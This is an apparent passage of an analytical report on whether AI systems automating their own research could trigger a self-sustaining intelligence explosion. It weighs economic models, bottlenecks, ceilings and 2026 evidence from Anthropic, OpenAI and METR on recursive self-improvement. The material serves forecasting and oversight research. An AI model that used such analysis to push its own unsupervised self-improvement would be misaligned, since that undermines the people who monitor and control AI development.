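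The first two rows of the table point to one of these missing features. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms improved faster for the largest training runs than for small ones, so some of the measured progress may have depended on companies using more compute every year. A training method that helps only in runs ten times larger than today's would add to the historical growth in efficiency, and so raise the estimate of r, but it wouldn't help a chain with a fixed stock of chips. Estimates from a period of rapid growth in compute may therefore be too high for a case where AI supplies all the extra research.

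The calculation could also understate the potential for acceleration, because the equation assumes that a company always uses its gains to run more copies of equally capable researchers. Ord notes that the company could instead use some of the research to make its systems more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that brought faster progress. He therefore regards the model as something of a lower bound, but nobody has a comparable equation for intelligence.

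More years of the same data would not separate these effects, because staff, compute and efficiency have all been growing together. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI labour in place of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

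## Finding what could stop or slow the chain

A chain with returns to research above 1 can still slow down, because the equation behind that test assumes that AI systems do all the research and nothing else runs short. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists several obstacles besides diminishing returns. Some research tasks may be hard to automate. Compute for experiments or data for training may run short. Some steps, such as training runs, take a long time however able the researchers are. The group, made up of academics, policy researchers and AI company staff, thinks AI progress could overcome all of these obstacles, but calls the evidence mixed and partly indirect.

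### Work that people still do

If people still do 10% of the original work, research can become at most ten times faster, even if machines do the rest instantly. In general,

largest possible speedup = 1 / h

where h is the share of the work that only people can do. The limit is 20 when h is 5%, and 100 when h is 1%.

This rule assumes that each project needs as much human work as before, but a laboratory might find ways to manage with less. Suppose the human task is choosing which experiments to run. If experiments become almost free, the laboratory can run many more of them and choose less carefully. Tadepalli describes this flexibility with a number he calls σ (sigma), which has nothing to do with the σ in Burtsev's ratio. When σ is 0, extra output on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. Higher values make it easier for one task to stand in for another. With unlimited AI labour,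 the limit becomes

(1 / h)^(1 / (1 − σ))

With h at 10%, this gives 10 when σ is 0, 100 when it is 0.5, and about 370 when it is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. He took that value from an economic model of AI automation, and he says no estimate of σ for AI research exists. So if 10% of the work is still human, the limit could be modest or very loose.

If h never changed, a limit of this kind would eventually stop a chain from accelerating. But better AI systems can take over some of the remaining human work, which raises the limit. Tadepalli tries to calculate two things, one of which is whether they can do so fast enough to keep the chain accelerating.

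### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli's model holds constant the number of human researchers and the amount of inference compute, which is the compute used to run finished models. It tracks two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks.

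The table applies his formula with σ = 0.61. The first column gives total AI labour as a multiple of the human staff, and the other columns give the laboratory's research output as a multiple of what the staff could produce alone.

| AI labour | Output if only people can do 10% of tasks | Output if only people can do 1% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 207 | 959 |
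| Unlimited | 367 | about 134,000 |

Greater efficiency moves the laboratory down the table, which helps less and less if people keep the same tasks. In the middle column, going from 1,000 to unlimited AI labour less than doubles the output. Greater capability moves the laboratory to the right, which doesn't raise output in the first row because the same small amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. Progress can therefore accelerate indefinitely only if both efficiency and capability improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits the pace.

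Each condition requires a rate of return above 1. The efficiency returns are r, applied to the efficiency of running finished models. The capability returns are the number of times the limit in the bottom row doubles when cumulative research doubles. If both exceed 1, progress eventually keeps accelerating even without growth in compute or staff, which Tadepalli calls an explosion. In his model, progress also becomes infinite in a finite time.

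To estimate the efficiency returns, he combines four studies. The one he trusts most finds that better software cut the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions by a factor of 3.22 a year. Two others find that training efficiency doubled every 8.4 months for language models and every nine months for image classifiers. The fourth counts only improvements that help equally at every scale, and finds a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. On his weighted average, efficiency grew 2.51-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew 2.36-fold. This gives efficiency returns of 1.07, so each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the twofold minimum the chain needs. The result depends heavily on the choice of studies, since the first alone would give returns of about 1.4 and the fourth alone about 0.1.

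Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon. He assumes a model can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. He uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks. On his estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If people still did half the work at a horizon of eight hours, they would do about 20% at 16 hours, 8% at 32 and 3% at 64. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to compute. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

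| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |

The intervals come from 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published evidence. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to estimate one. In another 37% of the simulations, capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. He therefore argues that the most useful thing to measure is how quickly it is becoming cheaper to run AI at a fixed level of performance. At his central estimate, cutting the efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion in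 the model.

The capability estimate of 3.45 is uncertain. The 60% figure depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had included tasks of one to four hours, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 30% of the remaining work, and the returns would fall to roughly 1.4. Setting σ to 0 has a similar effect, and making both changes lowers the returns to about 0.5.

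Measuring a task's difficulty by its length is also risky. Choosing the next experiment may take a good researcher ten minutes, so the model counts that job as automated once the horizon passes ten minutes, even if the AI chooses badly. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could run hundreds of experiments, but they dropped promising ideas after tests that showed nothing. If this kind of judgement improves more slowly than the horizon, people will keep more of the work than the calculation implies.

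Tadepalli lists several things his model leaves out. The most important is experiments' need for compute, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold. Other omissions make the model underestimate what AI could contribute to research. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient, even though such AI might make discoveries that people never would. The model also assumes that people always do some of the work, so it can't describe fully automated research.

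### Whether researchers can replace experiments

An AI company could have a million artificial researchers and still have only enough chips to test a few of their ideas. More thinking might reduce the number of tests it needs, since careful researchers design better experiments and discard bad ideas earlier. But the company would still have to train models to find out whether the remaining ideas work.

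*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well research labour can replace research compute by estimating the elasticity of substitution between them. This elasticity describes how strongly companies change their mix of the two when the relative price changes. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute and a company responds by using 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2.

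Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and AI multiplies the labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, total research effort rises about 30-fold. If it is 0.5, research effort doesn't quite double, and even unlimited labour would only double it.

If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can keep increasing research effort, and the only remaining condition is the familiar one that r is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a maximum, and progress can explode only if new ideas become easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did become easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

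They collected data on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic calculation gave an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute. A second calculation gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace compute at all.

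The calculations give different elasticities because the basic one counts compute, while the second counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Suppose that over several years, compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company uses 100 times as much of it per employee for research. That implies an elasticity of 2. Now suppose that its largest training runs also come to use 100 times as much compute. An experiment at that scale becomes ten times more expensive relative to wages, yet the company still runs the same number per employee, which implies an elasticity of zero.

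Both results are fragile. The data cover only 27 company-years, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one unit for research for every three it used for training. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu's figures suggest a very different split, with only about a tenth of OpenAI's development compute going to final training runs in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but could distort both if it changed.

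The basic estimate also drops to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 reverses the conclusion about an explosion. The second estimate stays near or below zero in all their checks, though it always uses the same assumed ratio.

Measuring how well small experiments predict large ones would be a better way to settle the question. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably shows what will work, a company can run 1,000 tests for the price of one full-sized test. But a fixed advantage of this size doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. Labour would escape the limit only if better researchers kept finding ways to learn more from small tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and think more research could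 plausibly improve the methods. An AI company could check how reliable its small tests are by recording how often their findings hold up in its largest models.

Running the AI researchers also takes compute, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a possible bottleneck separate from experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, the two compete, because a chip can't run a researcher and an experiment at the same time. More efficient software eases both shortages, but the company still has to decide how to divide the freed compute between them.

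### Shrinking generation times

Even with plenty of compute, a new model takes time to train, test and put to work. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. Such delays matter for Ord's theorem from the previous section, which sets two conditions for a chain to reach infinity in a finite time.

Ord gives two conditions. The generation times must add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a finite journey into infinitely many steps. The total gains must also grow without limit, which he calls boundlessness.

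If only finitely many generations finish before some date, and each adds a finite amount of ability, ability is still finite on that date. If infinitely many finish and their gains add up without limit, ability passes every level before that date.

A chain can meet both conditions with small, fixed gains. Suppose each generation adds one point of ability, the first takes a year, and each one after that takes half as long as the last. All the generations together take two years, so ability passes every possible score within that time. Ord uses "singularity" for the point at which a quantity in a model reaches infinity.

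Ord's more extreme examples show that knowing whether a chain has a singularity tells us little about how fast it grows. In the first, generation n takes 1/n of a year, and each generation multiplies ability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a 620-digit number in just over two years. But the sum of the times, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, is infinite, so this chain never has a singularity.

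In the second example, the generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and generation n adds only 1/n to ability. Mathematically, this chain does have a singularity, but it comes after about 100 years if the first generation takes one year. After half that time, ability has risen by only about 69 points, and each generation has to finish in less time than light takes to cross an atom, which no real developer could do.

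Ord takes from Solomonoff's work a series of doublings that take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on. This series meets both conditions, since all the doublings together take no more than four years. But building a chip or training a model takes some minimum time. The next table shows how many times faster the computers become if each generation still doubles the speed, but the time per generation halves only until it reaches a minimum.

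| Shortest possible generation | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | |
| 3 months | 32 | 537 million |
| 6 months | 16 | 65,536 |
| 1 year | 8 | 512 |
| 2 years | 4 | 32 |

Any minimum on the length of a generation removes the singularity, but with a minimum of three months, speed still grows 16-fold every year once the chain reaches that minimum. With a six-month minimum, the computers are thousands of times slower after ten years than with a three-month one, so the length of the shortest generation matters far more in practice than whether the equation contains an infinity.

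The figures of two years, one year and six months are Ord's simplification. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) started with computing costs that halved every four years. He expected them to halve every two years once AI systems matched the human community of computer scientists. If people then spent $10 million a year on more of these systems, his equations reached infinity after about 11 years. Spending ten times as much shortened this to 4.6 years, and spending a tenth as much lengthened it to 21.5. Solomonoff treated the infinity as a sign that the equations stop working near that point, and forecast a growth factor of at least 100 over the 11 years. He also admitted that costs could keep falling for that long only if people invented new technologies, as they had with transistors and integrated circuits.

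Nobody knows how short a generation of AI models can become. Ord points out that the possible feedback loops have very different lengths. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold in seconds, a better training method takes months to produce a better model, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The short loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of gains quickly unless the slower parts improve too. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid long training runs by making training more efficient or by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training. They don't know how far either approach can go.

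### Very fast growth without a singularity

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, found that whether faster-than-exponential growth ends in a singularity depends on the form of the equation. In the equations most economists use, it always does. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) first let the speed of progress equal ability raised to some power. A power of 1 gives exponential growth, and any higher power gives a singularity. The closer the power is to 1, the later the singularity comes. It takes 1 unit of time for a power of 2, 10 units for 1.1, and 100 for 1.01.

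He then set the speed of progress to A × (1 + log A), which rises only slightly faster than A. Ability grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. After three units of time it has grown about 190-million-fold, compared with 35-fold for the chain with a power of 1.1. The chain with a power of 1.1 does have a singularity, but it overtakes the faster-starting chain only close to its singularity.

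*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, an earlier note by Moravec (1999), shows how easily the modeller's assumptions decide the outcome. In its model, computers and people both add to knowledge, and knowledge makes computers more powerful. If total computing power grows in proportion to knowledge, progress is exponential. If each computer's power and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, total power grows with the square of knowledge, and there is a singularity. Both assumptions sound reasonable, and it would be hard to tell from a few years of data which one holds.

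Ord reaches a similar conclusion about real measurements. Suppose an AI system's ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this pattern continued, ability would grow about 310-fold in a year, and the growth rate would keep increasing, but ability would never become infinite. Measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out a singularity, because that depends on what happens afterwards. They can still show that progress is faster than companies and governments can handle.

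Ord thinks a real explosion might go through several phases. At first, progress is exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and growth accelerates. When generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Eventually progress levels off as ability approaches a ceiling. Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion as years of advances happening within months or less. That could happen during the middle phases without any quantity growing toward infinity.

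### Ceilings

A ceiling stops ability from rising, no matter how much research AI systems do. Ord separates the ceiling on intelligence itself, which writers often discuss, from several others that a chain could reach sooner. These ceilings have different causes, and a developer could get past some of them.

**Data.** A model can't learn what its training data don't contain. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may struggle to give useful demonstrations to systems already better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers avoid this problem by letting models make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass a check. AI research also allows fairly quick checks, since an agent can change some code and measure the result, but checking results in biology may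 need slow and expensive laboratory work. Cunningham and colleagues mention an argument by Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic progress helps models get more from the same data. If so, the limit set by data keeps rising.

**Algorithms.** Ord notes that the best possible neural network might be much less intelligent than some other kind of program running on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate while ability doesn't. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test, current methods can't exceed 80%, and each doubling of efficiency halves the gap. Three doublings raise its score to 70%, 75% and then 77.5%. After ten doublings, the model is 1,024 times as efficient and scores 79.98%. A company could run 1,024 times as many copies, but none would score above 80%.

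**Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below the limits that physics sets. Surpassing it would require developing another kind of hardware, which takes much longer than changing software. Materials and energy are also limited. Ord observes that the solar system has only one star and that expansion to others would be slow.

Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn new facts, could lose a game that started from a bad enough position, and couldn't predict some chaotic systems. These limits don't prevent a machine from being far more intelligent than people, though they count against stories in which a superintelligence can do anything.

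A chain far below its ceiling barely slows down. In the standard model of growth towards a ceiling, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling that ability has reached. A chain at 1% of its ceiling grows 99% as fast as it would with no ceiling, and at 10% it grows 90% as fast. Years of steady progress are therefore weak evidence that a chain will reach superintelligence, because even a ceiling ten times its current ability might be below that level.

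### Whether a chain could stall below superintelligence

Ord includes the possibility that a weakness in the first AI system could stop progress long before it reaches the limits of data, algorithms or hardware. For instance, a chain might get much better at everything a computer can check but never learn to choose good research directions. It would then produce superhuman mathematicians and programmers without being superintelligent in the broad sense. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Either kind could stop improving while the other continues.

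People could supply the missing judgement, so the chain need not stop, but human work would then limit its speed again. If choosing directions took 5% of the original research effort and people still had to do all of it, research could become at most 20 times faster. This would still be a huge change, but better AI would add little more speed once the chain got close to that limit.

A stall near human ability would need a specific explanation, because there is no obvious reason for the limits of silicon or of intelligence to lie there. The most plausible explanation is that a model that learns only by imitating people may stop improving at about the level of the best examples in its training data. AlphaGo Zero avoided this by playing against itself, with the rules of Go determining who won. Nobody has yet shown that a chain can do the same for abilities that lack such a reliable check.

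A stall may also be temporary. A chain that improves only its own software gets chips, laboratory data and human ideas from outside, and these would keep arriving during a stall. More chips might make a new training method practical, or a human researcher might find an algorithm that the AI systems had missed. The chain could then accelerate again, but until then it would advance only as fast as people and factories could supply what it lacked.

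## Applying the tests to AI companies in 2026

The leading AI companies have passed the usefulness threshold for much of their own research by nearly every measure they publish. It is much harder to tell whether they have passed the return threshold. Most of the figures are self-reported, and most describe how much work AI does rather than how much sooner a better model arrives.

### Anthropic's figures

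Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. This is good evidence that Claude is useful for programming, since engineers would be unlikely to accept so much code if using it took more time than it saved. But it has little bearing on returns, because the amount of progress per line of code varies.

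Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that the company had used in a risk report and found that it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. That difficulty applies to the March poll too.

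A third figure comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude is clearly above the usefulness threshold for this job, where a computer can time every attempt.

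But Anthropic warns that the 52-fold gain is not a real-world training speedup, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. In METR's speedrun study, where people had already been improving the code for almost two years, the best agent gained only about 1.5%. A large gain in one part of training can also have a small effect on the whole. If code of this kind used half of a company's training compute, making it 52 times as fast would make training 1.96 times as efficient, and speeding up that code further could never make training more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such improvements to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve limit it.

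Two other tests are closer to research judgement. In the first, Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic then tried 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. So Claude could be useful as a second opinion, but a laboratory that always followed its suggestions would abandon many good decisions.

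In the second test, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety question of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. In Burtsev's terms, much of the potential gain did not survive the development process.

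### The share of research that Claude leads

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale, which Anthropic took from Epoch AI. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no person involved. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

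An article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic calculated this. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Nobody outside the company has published a check of these ratings. The rise may also look more sudden than it was, because a small improvement can move a task across the level 4 threshold.

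The index is relevant to usefulness and to the limit that human work sets. If Claude took over 26% of the work completely and did nothing for the rest, research could become at most 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because supervision takes time. The index doesn't measure either effect, so we can't use it to calculate how much faster research goes.

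### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements. People still set the priorities, decide which results to pursue, and choose whether to train larger versions.

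By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A typical researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at customer prices. But an agent-workday is not equivalent to a human workday, since an agent can spend eight hours on an approach that doesn't work.

Over the previous six months, people also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The system can still meet the usefulness threshold with this much help. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours, and instructing the agent, stepping in and checking the result take 90 minutes. By the break-even rule, the agent saves time if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. But agents that need people to step in this often are a long way from running a research programme alone. The success rates are also approximate,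 because an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes.

OpenAI's evidence on returns is weaker. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025, but the company had also acquired much more compute. High-level planning still made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, for security reasons. The following week, the compute used in one kind of training for models of that class fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed compute went to other models. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, which hints that compute is a bottleneck. If it is, adding more artificial researchers will speed up research less than their number suggests.

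### METR's estimate of the pace

The most direct evidence about returns is whether models are improving faster than before. Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes how estimates of the speedup rose within weeks, from 1.5 times or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5.

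METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from mid-August to late October, and published its findings on 5 November. The main result, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's mainly because METR included models that the company had not yet released.

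Overall, METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks has become roughly twice as fast, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in compute did not cause the change. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Most of AI's contribution came from researchers using it as an assistant, not from AI working alone.

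The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

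Even so, this is much better evidence than a staff poll, because METR compared the models themselves and drew its own conclusions. It suggests that AI now contributes to the next generation of models at one company, but it does not show that progress would keep accelerating without more compute and staff.

### The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether the loop is strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. Their condition is

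r × p × s > 1

where r is the returns to research, p is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from one more point on the Epoch index, and s is how strongly the index responds to more efficient software. The product is the strength of the loop, or how much of another index point each point eventually pays for.

They set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year. They set s at 6.5 based on how models' scores rose with training compute. At that value, doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling the software's efficiency adds the same.

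There is almost no direct evidence for p, but for each one-point gain to lead to another, p would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Suppose a new model scores one point higher and increases research effort by 15%. If r is 1, the extra research eventually makes the software 15% more efficient, which adds about one more point (0.15 × 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive to pass this test.

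To estimate the actual value, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave researchers no overall uplift in early 2025, and take the later fourfold uplift from Anthropic's poll. An increase of 9% per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points, so p is about 0.09 and the strength of the loop is about 0.56. They conclude that AI progress was not accelerating in a self-sustaining way over this period. But they think p is rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

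METR's later finding of a doubled pace may seem to contradict this, but a loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. If growth in compute and staff adds one point, a loop with a strength of 0.56 adds another 0.56, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3. This is the same sum as for Turing's subcritical pile. In the long run,

pace compared with no feedback = 1 / (1 − strength of the loop)

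so a doubled pace needs a strength of only 0.5. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration that METR measured, a strength of a little over 0.4 would be enough. These are long-run values, and a single year could give a misleading picture in either direction. The feedback may not have had its full effect yet, or a sudden rise in research effort may have brought a burst of easy gains that will fade.

### How sensitive the result is

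The conclusion depends heavily on r. The table uses the estimates of efficiency growth that the paper collects to show how much uplift Opus 4.8 would have had to provide over the same 16 points for the loop to reach the threshold.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Uplift needed if research effort triples every year | Uplift needed if research effort doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | about 790 times | 67 times |
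| 2.5 times | 19 times | 6.4 times |
| 3 times (the estimate they use) | 12 times | 4.7 times |
| 3.5 times | 8.7 times | 3.9 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |

With their inputs, the reported fourfold uplift is far too small. With efficiency growing tenfold a year, it would have been more than enough.

The uplift is just as uncertain. The fourfold figure comes from staff describing Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap to Opus 4.8. If the true uplift was only twofold, p falls to about 0.04. Twofold is roughly the lowest uplift that Kwa infers from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code, though others at METR disagree with him. Research effort also includes experiments as well as researchers' work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has that weight, a fourfold uplift raises total research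 effort only 1.6 times, and the strength of the loop falls from 0.56 to about 0.19.

Averaging over 16 points could hide a recent crossing of the threshold. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 10% in total, the last eight must have raised it 3.6-fold. The p for those last eight would be about 0.16, just above the threshold.

The newest polls don't settle this. By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting a 12-fold uplift from the company's best internal model, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A doubling would put p above the threshold if the new model scored less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5, but p would be only about 0.08 if it scored nine points higher. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers, and one person's speedup is not the same as the whole company's.

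The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better models, which pays for more chips, which help to produce still better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this feedback adds to the strength of the software loop. If the software loop is at 0.56, the economic feedback would have to contribute another 0.44 to reach the threshold, and nobody has estimated whether it does. Shortages of compute or data would weaken the loop. Two of the paper's authors describe the calibration in a note for METR as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". That seems right. The calibration is useful for finding out which measurements matter, but it can't show that the loop is safely below the threshold.

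### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could measure and release.

| What nobody outside knows | What companies could publish |
|---|---|
| How fast efficiency has grown since 2024 | The compute used to train recent models, and efficiency gains at several sizes of model |
| How fast research effort is growing | Spending on staff, experiments and running AI for research, with the change in prices; staff numbers by seniority and type of work |
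| How much each gain in ability adds to research | Randomised trials of better models; the share of technical advances that AI produced; results on real training problems for people, AI and both together |

The trials in the last row would measure how much more a slightly better model helps than its predecessor, because the calibration needs that figure. Most studies of uplift compare AI with no AI.

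OpenAI has released one relevant number. It reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth rate is of little use without the starting share. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would hardly affect total research effort, but a rise from 0.5% to 50% would make research effort grow far faster than the threefold rate in the calibration, and the simple method of estimating r would no longer work.

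McCandlish's objection to revealing what drives the speedup applies only partly to this list. A company can state how much it spends on experiments without describing them, although its rivals would still learn something about its priorities.

### Whether the loop has begun

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Anthropic made a similar claim that month, saying that AI systems "have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves" (quoted by Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI also sees early signs of recursive self-improvement. Ramez Naam, the software engineer whom Vinding quotes on Intel, looked at much the same evidence in September and found that AI was doing more of the work than before,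 but that the gains were not compounding.

These statements are compatible. Amodei's is true if recursive self-improvement means AI helping to make better AI, which Naam accepts is happening. But recursive self-improvement has not begun by Anthropic's own definition, which requires full autonomy, because Claude did none of the measured work at level 5. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios in May that there was a better than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028, implying that this had not happened yet.

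People disagree about how much AI has sped up progress, and recent evidence points to a larger effect than some expected. In May, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate is now about twofold, at least for Anthropic. This is evidence against the view that AI's help was too small to change the pace, but not against Naam's narrower claim, because the pace can double without compounding.

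People also disagree about what will happen next. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full automation less than a year away, and he sees no clear bottleneck. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, argued in June that shortages of data and compute are obstacles. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has no confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. According to McCandlish, METR also found that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training models. If that remains true, human work will limit the speedup, as in the examples of the last human task.

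Further measurements of the pace could distinguish a stronger loop from a one-time gain. If the strength of the loop stays near 0.5 and compute and staff keep growing at the same rates, Anthropic's progress should level off at about twice its old speed. If each new model strengthens the loop, the pace should keep rising, to three times the old speed at a strength of 0.67 and five times at 0.8. A deliberate slowdown would make the measurements harder to interpret, because it could also make the pace level off. Amodei called for a slowdown in September (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose warning appeared on the same holiday weekend as his company's figures (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).
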